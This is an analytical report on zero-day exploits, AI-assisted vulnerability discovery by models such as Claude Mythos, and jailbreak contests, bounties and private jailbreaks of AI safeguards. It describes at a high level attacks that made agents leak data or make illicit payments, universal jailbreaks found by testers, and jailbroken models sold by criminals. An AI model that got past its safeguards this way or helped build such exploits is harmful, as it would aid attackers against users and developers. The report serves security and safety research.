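Some zero-days become public because defenders catch an attacker using them. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, counts 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available.

They say they can count only what someone has detected and disclosed. All 90 flaws now have patches. The list could not include an exploit that, like most of BUSBY's, still worked in secret at the end of the year.

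Detection also varies by product. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 of the zero-days in edge devices, such as the routers and security appliances between a company's network and the internet, and think the true number is higher because most of these devices can't run the usual monitoring software. Browsers accounted for under 10% of the total, a historic low. Better browser security is probably one reason, but Charrier and colleagues believe attackers have also become better at hiding.

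The count for mobile devices rose from 9 to 15 partly because researchers recovered more complete attacks. Breaking into a phone can take a chain of several flaws, and some of the 2025 chains had three or more. The number of known flaws can therefore rise while the number of attacks falls. For example, nine attacks with one known flaw each would give a count of 9, and five attacks with three known flaws each would give 15.

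According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited that year, so statements about who uses them are based on less than half of the total. Google linked 18 of the 42 to commercial surveillance companies. Charrier and colleagues report that these companies overtook traditional state espionage groups for the first time, but the 48 unattributed cases could easily reverse that order.

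In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source administration tool, provided the attacker already had a valid password. Criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the vulnerability and thinks it may have stopped the attack.

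The evidence that AI was involved was mostly stylistic. The script had tutorial-like explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script. Google had high confidence in both conclusions, and argued that language models are good at spotting this type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust.

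For a case to count as the first, Google had to find the exploit, recognise that the flaw was new and connect the exploit to AI. Google might have missed the connection to AI if the criminals had deleted the comments and the fake score. The announcement therefore shows that attackers had begun using AI this way by then, but they may have started much earlier. IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, calling the case "the tip of the iceberg", and reports that another security expert, Adrian Sanabria, doubted that it was the first.

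### Is AI making secrets shorter-lived?

D'Antoine argues that buyers of exploits for popular software should assume that someone else will soon find the same flaw, even though it may still be secret. Exploits have traditionally been valuable because buyer and seller could assume that nobody else knew of the flaw. Many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on skills that used to be scattered among people who didn't share them. The most popular software is a natural target for those models, and it is also what exploit buyers want to break into.

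D'Antoine calls an exploit for a flaw of this kind a "half-day". It is worth as much as any other zero-day for a brief period, so its owner has to use it quickly. This is plausible, but d'Antoine offers a model of the market without measured lifetimes. The main supporting figures are rising counts of published vulnerabilities, which d'Antoine concedes don't translate directly into useful exploits.

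Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These totals include flaws that already had patches, which is why the 2025 figure is higher than the 90 zero-days for that year. But Google attributed the increase to attackers' speed in turning dangerous flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of its analysts suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the software before and after a patch than to look for new flaws.

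Finding a flaw has also become much cheaper, at least in one test. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports tests of publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The models couldn't find it in May 2026, but found it for $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI vulnerability testing, chose the example and knew there was a flaw to find. An attacker who doesn't know this would also pay for searches that find nothing, but a roughly tenfold drop in two months is still evidence that finding flaws is getting cheaper.

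Cheaper discovery threatens a stockpile only if the new finders discover flaws that are in it. Suppose an agency holds 10 flaws in a program that has 1,000, and AI finds 100 at random. On average, the agency loses one. If the program has only 120 flaws, the agency loses about eight. Ablon and Bogart recognised that the low overlap in their data could mean that flaws are either plentiful or very hard to find. The large batches of flaws that AI developers now report to software makers can't alone show which is true, although the overlap between independent finders can help researchers estimate how many flaws remain.

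AI's discoveries won't be random either. If several companies' models have similar training, they may keep finding the same flaws, which would expose some secret exploits quickly and leave others undiscovered. The exploits that last would then be those that depend on something the models are bad at. RAND's data on exploit lifetimes can't show whether this is happening, since they stop in 2016.

### Are exploits getting dearer?

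Advertised prices for exploits had been rising for years. Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 at its launch in November 2015, with a temporary promotion at $1 million, to $2 million in 2019. The Dubai broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a complete attack on a phone in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. The usual explanation is that phones became harder to break into, which fits the longer exploit chains in Google's data for 2025.

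A chain is also more fragile than a single flaw, because patching any one of its flaws can break it. If each of three flaws has an independent 5.7% chance of being discovered within a year, the chain has a 16% chance of failing in that time. If AI raised the chance to 20% per flaw, nearly half of such chains would fail within a year. Owners would need replacement flaws, and sellers might charge more for them than before.

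The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thin and mixed. In March 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a full attack on the messaging app Telegram. According to the compilation, the broker cut its $20 million phone offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. But the TechCrunch story it cites for this has a headline about a new startup offering $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone, so the reported cut may be a mistake. These are all offers, and they predate Claude Mythos and the surge in published flaws. A sharp change in what buyers actually pay could take years to become public, as the FBI's iPhone purchase did.

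Higher prices would not refute the half-day argument. Suppose a government pays $2 million for an exploit and uses it for 20 months, at a cost of $100,000 a month. If exploits lasted only five months, the government would need four of them for the same access. At $1 million each, the price of an exploit would have halved, but the monthly cost of access to the target's phone would have doubled. To tell whether AI is eroding these secrets, an observer would need to know both how long each exploit worked and what it sold for, and price lists give neither.

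## Vulnerabilities found by AI and not yet disclosed

Anthropic holds a large collection of undisclosed software flaws. It keeps them secret because publishing a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers, whereas exploit brokers keep flaws secret to protect a sale. Most of Anthropic's collection comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

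Anthropic's own researchers wrote the technical account of the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of them unpatched, so they could describe less than 1% of them. They argued that this was enough to show a substantial leap in capability, but the argument works only if the vulnerabilities they described resemble the ones they withheld.

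### What Anthropic showed in April

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted Mythos, in effect, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file. Another copy of Mythos then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and interesting, which removed flaws that would matter to almost nobody.

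One of the showcased flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another machine has confirmed receiving. An attacker could claim to have received data at a position about two billion bytes away from the real data, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD then treated that position as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. As a result, it deleted the only gap on the list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

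The run that found this flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a defence that confines an attack to one part of the program.

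Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called this evidence a "highlight reel". They asked how often Mythos had raised false alarms, because skilled people would still have to sort through the output of a model that raises thousands of them.

### What the cryptographic commitments prove

Carlini and colleagues published 15 cryptographic commitments for some of the flaws they couldn't describe. Each is a fingerprint of a vulnerability report or an exploit, calculated with the standard hash function SHA-3. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the fingerprint or write a different document with the same one. A matching report would therefore prove that Anthropic had that text on 7 April.

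A commitment proves nothing else, and Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Once a file is revealed, someone still has to reproduce the flaw to show that it is real, search earlier reports to show that it is new, and judge how much damage it could do.

Commitments can also mislead if the company that made them chooses which ones to open. It could commit to 100 guesses, wait to see which were right, and open only those. Anthropic guarded against this by promising to open every listed commitment within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. But a commitment has no deadline until Anthropic reports the flaw.

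In May Anthropic added a public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint and marks the findings it withdraws, which makes it harder to drop failures quietly. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the fingerprint and a date, so they can count these failures but can't examine them.

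The dates on the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint appeared online. Outsiders can verify only that an entry existed when it was first published. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by about the end of August, so for many findings the provable date could be weeks or months later than the recorded one.

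### The May count

The first detailed figures came in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May on its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read:

| Stage | Findings | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
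| Valid | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| Disclosed to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Reviewers or maintainers where available, otherwise Claude |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers |
| Given a public advisory | 65 | Maintainers |

The 530 are not a subset of the 1,094, because some maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had asked for reports without waiting for outside review. Anthropic sent 1,129 such reports, 175 of which Mythos had rated high or critical. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 disclosures at all severities, so about 70% of the reports that maintainers received had not been through outside review.

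Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 assessed findings, or 62.4%, as high or critical severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870, and rounded the result to "nearly 3,900". The 65 flaws with public advisories are 1.7% of this estimate, and the 75 with patches are 1.9%.

The calculation assumes that the 1,752 findings are representative of the other 4,450, but Anthropic didn't choose them at random. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers first. If the remaining findings hold up only half as often, the total falls to about 2,500 and the share with advisories rises to 2.6%. If none of them hold up, the total is 1,094 and the share is 5.9%. The 3,900 figure is uncertain, but on any of these assumptions the public could see only a small fraction of the serious flaws.

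The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out flaws that Mythos underrated. A November table on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) compares severity ratings by Claude models with those of the outside firms, which raised 38 of 438 findings from medium or low to high or critical. At the same rate, the 16,817 candidates that Mythos had rated below high in May would contain nearly 1,500 additional serious flaws. That sample isn't random either, so the number is only a rough indication.

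### Who decides what is serious

In the same table, the models appear to judge severity very well. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of them (96%). In May, reviewers had upheld that rating for only 1,094 of 1,587 valid findings (69%).

The ratings may have improved, but selection could also explain much of the difference. The table covers only reviewed findings on the ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority given to serious ones. A finding that the firms downgraded to medium is therefore less likely to appear in the table.

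In late August, Garrity compared the ledger's findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't have. A flaw that looks critical in isolation may be harmless in practice because attackers can't reach the component it's in.

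### The count in November

The latest dashboard figures are from 2 November and cover all of Anthropic's models. The number of confirmed findings for May comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
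| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported findings that had been patched had risen from 6% to 12%, and the share of all candidates from 0.4% to 1.7%. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and found 94.2% of them valid. This partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms, but the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is also weak evidence about the 31,590 candidates that had received no outside review.

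In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without an advisory, and the people who write patches were overloaded. By November the reports from before 22 May were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about 60% would still have been unpatched. Duplicates and unannounced fixes make the true share somewhat lower, but recent reporting can no longer explain it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

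Anthropic also said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the 75 bugs that already had patches, it is too short, because it leaves out the 455 still unpatched. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis on their zero-days to avoid this mistake.

Outsiders have had trouble reconciling the records. In June VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, found 27 fixed vulnerabilities on the ledger and 88 advisories on the dashboard. The FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing, though the November list includes it. In August Garrity found 421 patched findings on the dashboard and 202 on the ledger, and suspected that AI had helped to write the ledger with too little human review. He also found 18 flaws that others had patched during the delay before Anthropic reported them.

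The dashboard covers only open-source software. Anthropic says that its Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own products in the first month, but there is no public list of these flaws. One partner, the web security company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

### Tests that don't depend on secret flaws

Researchers can publish every success and failure when they test models on flaws that already have patches, because the embargo doesn't apply. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests. In ExploitBench, models tried to exploit 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Mythos was able to run arbitrary code by exploiting 21 of them. Only one other model managed this, with two flaws, and it needed a proprietary set of tools. ExploitGym has 898 flaws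 in a wider range of software. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15.

Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, although the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts. A model may also have read about old flaws in training, which is not a problem with zero-days. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos refer to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports independent tests in which the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, a kind no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus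 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the test didn't penalize setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. Its performance was still improving when it reached the computing limit, which suggests that the test understated its ability.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines much of this evidence into a single index of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Seven months is a large lead in this field, but the intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller than the four-month difference between the central estimates.

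Epoch also cleared up confusion about which version of Mythos people had tested. Some evaluators had used an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos couldn't complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

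Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. New high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Later Epoch AI data showed a more than 3.5-fold increase on the previous monthly record. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Companies that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even if the model is no better. Mozilla's results allow a closer comparison. It found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, but the two searches may have differed in effort.

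### Small models and the showcased flaws

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested whether finding the showcased flaws required Mythos. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw and some explanation of what the function did. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole chain of errors, another got part of it, and a third called the code robust.

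Finding a flaw in a few lines of code that someone else has picked out is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Fort acknowledges this and says the tests don't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own. A model that flags every piece of code would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test. After a reader raised false alarms, Fort ran six models on the patched FreeBSD code. Only one correctly called it safe in all three trials, and three never did.

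AISLE's *System Over Model* answers part of the objection. Its scanner found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the code in advance, using models as small as the cheapest one in the first test. This casts doubt on whether the FreeBSD case demonstrates a new level of skill at finding flaws. It doesn't affect the evidence on exploits, where Fort thinks models like Mythos are ahead of others.

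Fort made a broader comparison in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, and found that Anthropic and AISLE each had three CVEs in the same FreeBSD release cycle. Fort counted only public findings and acknowledged that both companies might have others under embargo. Because so many of Anthropic's findings are unpublished, a tie in public CVEs is weak evidence about which system finds more vulnerabilities.

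### One bug in curl

The sceptics' other main evidence came from curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent the maintainers a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

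Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, so Mythos was searching code after those fixes had removed the easier flaws. Stenberg makes the same point and adds that one project can't settle the matter. Epoch took the result as a sign that earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos could have found.

Later discoveries show that many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them credited to AISLE. In early October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22, including one rated high severity, a rating the curl project had given only twice since 2021. Some of these may be in code written after the scan, but Mythos missed the 25-year-old flaw, which was certainly there in May.

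These discoveries weaken the argument that the scan found little because curl had almost nothing left to find. They don't show that other tools are better, because they took many researchers months of work, while one person ran the scan once. The curl result is useful evidence because the maintainers published all of it, including the false alarms. If a company that keeps its results private had run a similarly disappointing scan, the public would probably never have known.

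### How the visible flaws differ from the rest

Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. In the May figures, they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws disclosed as high or critical (14%) but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%), so most of the patched flaws were serious.

The patched flaws may still be the easier ones to fix, since a flaw that needs a one-line change will probably be patched sooner than one that requires a redesign. Carlini and colleagues said that the zero-day exploits they could discuss in April were the simplest, and that the flaws used in their attacks on web browsers, some of which chained several flaws together, were still unpatched. On this evidence, the public record understates the difficulty of the exploits Mythos can produce.

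The showcased examples bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because they show Mythos at its best. The OpenBSD flaw was the most critical that Mythos found in that system in a thousand runs. To illustrate exploit writing, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos try to exploit 40 known Linux flaws. It succeeded with more than half, and they wrote up the two that they thought best demonstrated its abilities. A reader who took these examples as typical would expect far too much from an ordinary run.

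Neither group reports how often the model is wrong on findings that were not selected for review. Anthropic could estimate this by having the outside firms assess a random sample of 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates. That would give the share of valid findings to within about five percentage points. It would also take fairly little work, since the firms have already reviewed 16 times that many.

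## Jailbreaks in contests, bounty programmes and private hands

A software flaw that goes through coordinated disclosure usually leaves a patch, an advisory and a CVE number, but a jailbreak can work for months and then stop without any public trace. The company that hosts the model fixes it on its own servers, often by retraining a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers), so it has no patch to send to customers. Jailbreaks have no standard catalogue either, and the industry has no agreed way to rate their severity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

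Many jailbreaks are just text, so anyone who sees one can reuse it for free. Using a jailbreak can also reveal it to the developer, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. A software exploit, by contrast, runs on the victim's machine, where the software's maker can't see it. OpenAI explains in the system card for GPT-5.6 that it monitors for dangerous requests and can suspend or ban the accounts behind them. An outside tester who reports a jailbreak may therefore give the developer grounds to ban their account.

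Models with downloadable weights are an exception. Users run them on their own computers, so the developer can neither see a jailbreak nor fix it.

### From open challenges to private bounties

Most bounty programmes pay for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two attempts to find one. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To win up to $15,000, a participant needed one jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed it, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

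Anthropic then built a version that refused less, and in February 2025 invited the public to spend a week attacking it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic announced prizes on the third day. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

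In its published results, Anthropic named the winners, showed how many people passed each question and reported errors by its automated grader, but described the successful attacks only by general type. It counted 339 participants, which is also the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried that question and failed.

Later programmes have offered more money, and OpenAI's have been much less open:

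| Programme | Who could take part | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Invited testers | Ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | Vetted applicants and invited testers | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Vetted applicants and invited testers | Five questions | $25,000 |
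| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in partnership with the bounty platform HackerOne.

The terms of OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty (OpenAI, 2025) put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same wording. Participants can't disclose their successful or failed attempts to break the model, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to report how many there were of each.

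OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned these separate contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find or because the old reward had attracted too few good testers, but the increase alone doesn't show which.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

The numbers in the two Anthropic results are too small to show that the prototype was stronger than the version that replaced it, although it looks stronger. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 3,000 hours without a success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours would pass without a success 44% of the time. The results also depend on the participants' skill, which hours of effort don't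 measure.

A contest can also have no winner because somebody found a jailbreak and kept it private. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak the participants could find, and an 80% chance that one of them finds it if it exists. If the finder would certainly claim the prize, a contest with no winner lowers the observer's estimate that the jailbreak exists from 50% to 17%. If there is only a 50% chance that the finder would claim it, the estimate falls to 38%. An unclaimed prize is therefore much weaker evidence of a strong defence when finders have good reasons to stay quiet.

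People who find jailbreaks may well have reasons to keep them private. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid works out at about $15 per hour of participants' time, which is poor pay for a skilled security researcher. Claiming a prize also means giving the method to the developer, who will try to block it. But a jailbreak may stop working at any time, so a guaranteed $20,000 now could be worth more than a secret that might be useless next month. Some people also take part for the reputation, which they can earn only if the organiser publishes their names.

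Results also depend on what a programme counts as success. Anthropic's first programme counted only universal jailbreaks, which had to work on all ten of its questions. Willison (2025) was disappointed by this, since a method that worked on only some of them would also have revealed a gap in the defences. Someone who wants to make one chemical weapon doesn't need a jailbreak that works on all ten questions.

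In other respects the public challenge was easier than a real attack. Anthropic gave participants an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could find out only by trying the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and block new methods as they appeared.

### A contest that counted the failures

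In 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AISI ran a much larger public contest. Participants attacked 22 AI agents (models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf) in 44 realistic scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attacks, over 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing data without authorisation or making an illicit payment.

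That is a success rate of about 3.3% per attack. If each attack had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and 97% in a hundred. The organisers found a similar pattern when they collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark and tested it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

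The contest is unusually informative because the organisers published the number of attempts as well as successes. The 3.3% is still not a typical attacker's success rate, because participants chose what to submit and could repeat a method that worked. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

AISI later used attacks from the contest to check whether more capable models are harder to break. It found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This suggests that a company can't protect itself from jailbreaks just by using a more capable model.

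### How long experts need

UK AISI also tests safeguards privately, in partnership with developers. For two years it shared its results mainly with companies and within government. In December 2025 it released its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which says that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

In the report's best-known comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another, released six months later. AISI presents this 40-fold increase as a sign of significant progress but names neither system, so outsiders can't tell which company improved or whether one company made both.

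The expert broke the weaker system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the stronger system took 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore arises because inventing a method takes longer than looking one up. If the public method had been secret, the weaker system might have taken much longer to break without being any safer.

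Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had put far more work into the biological safeguards. A reader who saw only the biological result would greatly overestimate how well the model was defended against other requests.

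The 3,700 hours spent on Anthropic's public challenge include the time of everyone who failed, so they aren't directly comparable with the seven hours AISI's expert took. The average participant spent about 11 hours. Anthropic didn't publish how long the winners took, but if they spent about the average, their effort was close to that of AISI's expert. When a company reports the total hours for a contest and a tester reports the time for one success, two equally strong systems can appear to differ in strength by a factor of hundreds.

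AISI has kept finding jailbreaks in newer models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

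The record for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, looks much better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, the share of severe biological requests that the model resisted rose from 10% to 98%. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

The improvement on known attacks is so large that it is probably real. The firms' failure to find a new jailbreak is harder to interpret. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do forbidden work without making it much worse at that work, so the firms may have found lesser ones. OpenAI's own searches, which used inside information about the safeguards, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company says it acted to block them. The jailbreak-testing section of Astra's system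 card also has no results from AISI, the tester that had broken every earlier system, and no statement of whether AISI tested Astra's safeguards.

### Jailbreaks in private hands

Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a leading model, and described the jailbreak in an unpublished report. The US government responded by imposing export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks, until 1 July.

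Hardly anyone outside the dispute could judge whether this was justified. Anthropic complained at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Anthropic later tested the findings and said several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. If true, this is a strong point, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the public couldn't repeat the test without the report.

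After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last criterion, a public method gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. That makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, but it also gives a developer another reason to prefer confidentiality. The scale also can't cover a jailbreak that only a criminal knows about.

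Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) show in *Malla* that criminals sell the use of jailbroken models. They examined 212 malicious services built on language models and recovered 182 prompts that got around the safeguards of commercial models. The study doesn't show what anyone would pay for a universal jailbreak of a well-defended frontier model. Leaked contracts and a court case establish some real prices for software exploits, but the only evidence on private sales of high-end jailbreaks seems to be anecdotal.

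A market for jailbreaks might be small. Like exploit sellers, jailbreak sellers would struggle to prove what they have before they are paid, since a buyer can copy a jailbreak after seeing it once. They could get around this by selling the model's answers and keeping the method secret, which would also keep it out of the public record.

### Publishing or withholding the method

The case for withholding a working jailbreak is stronger than for most software flaws. Someone with no technical skill may be able to use it immediately, and a developer may not have a complete fix. Publishing can also endanger other companies' customers, since the attacks in the Gray Swan contest often worked on several models. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, the answers are dangerous in themselves and can keep circulating after the developer fixes the model.

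But secrecy makes a company's claims hard to check. Outsiders can't confirm that a jailbreak worked, that the fix stops variations of it or that a rival's model resists it. Other developers with the same weakness may not hear of it. Anthropic's report on its public challenge is a reasonable compromise, because it gives the number of successes and the general types of attack without the prompts. OpenAI could similarly publish how many people took part in its private bounties, how long they spent and how many succeeded, since those figures would give attackers little help.

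### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a public model without the developer's permission avoid confidentiality terms but may break the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages this work. They ask developers to commit not to take legal action against people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts. They consider companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, because the companies choose who takes part and may favour friendly researchers.

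Because a criminal can also claim to be doing research, Longpre and colleagues would protect only those who follow rules on responsible disclosure. They suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies help decide who qualifies. Developers already do some vetting themselves. OpenAI gives verified security professionals and biology researchers broader access to its models, though it continues to monitor them. Independent vetting would matter most for researchers whose findings are likely to embarrass the developer.

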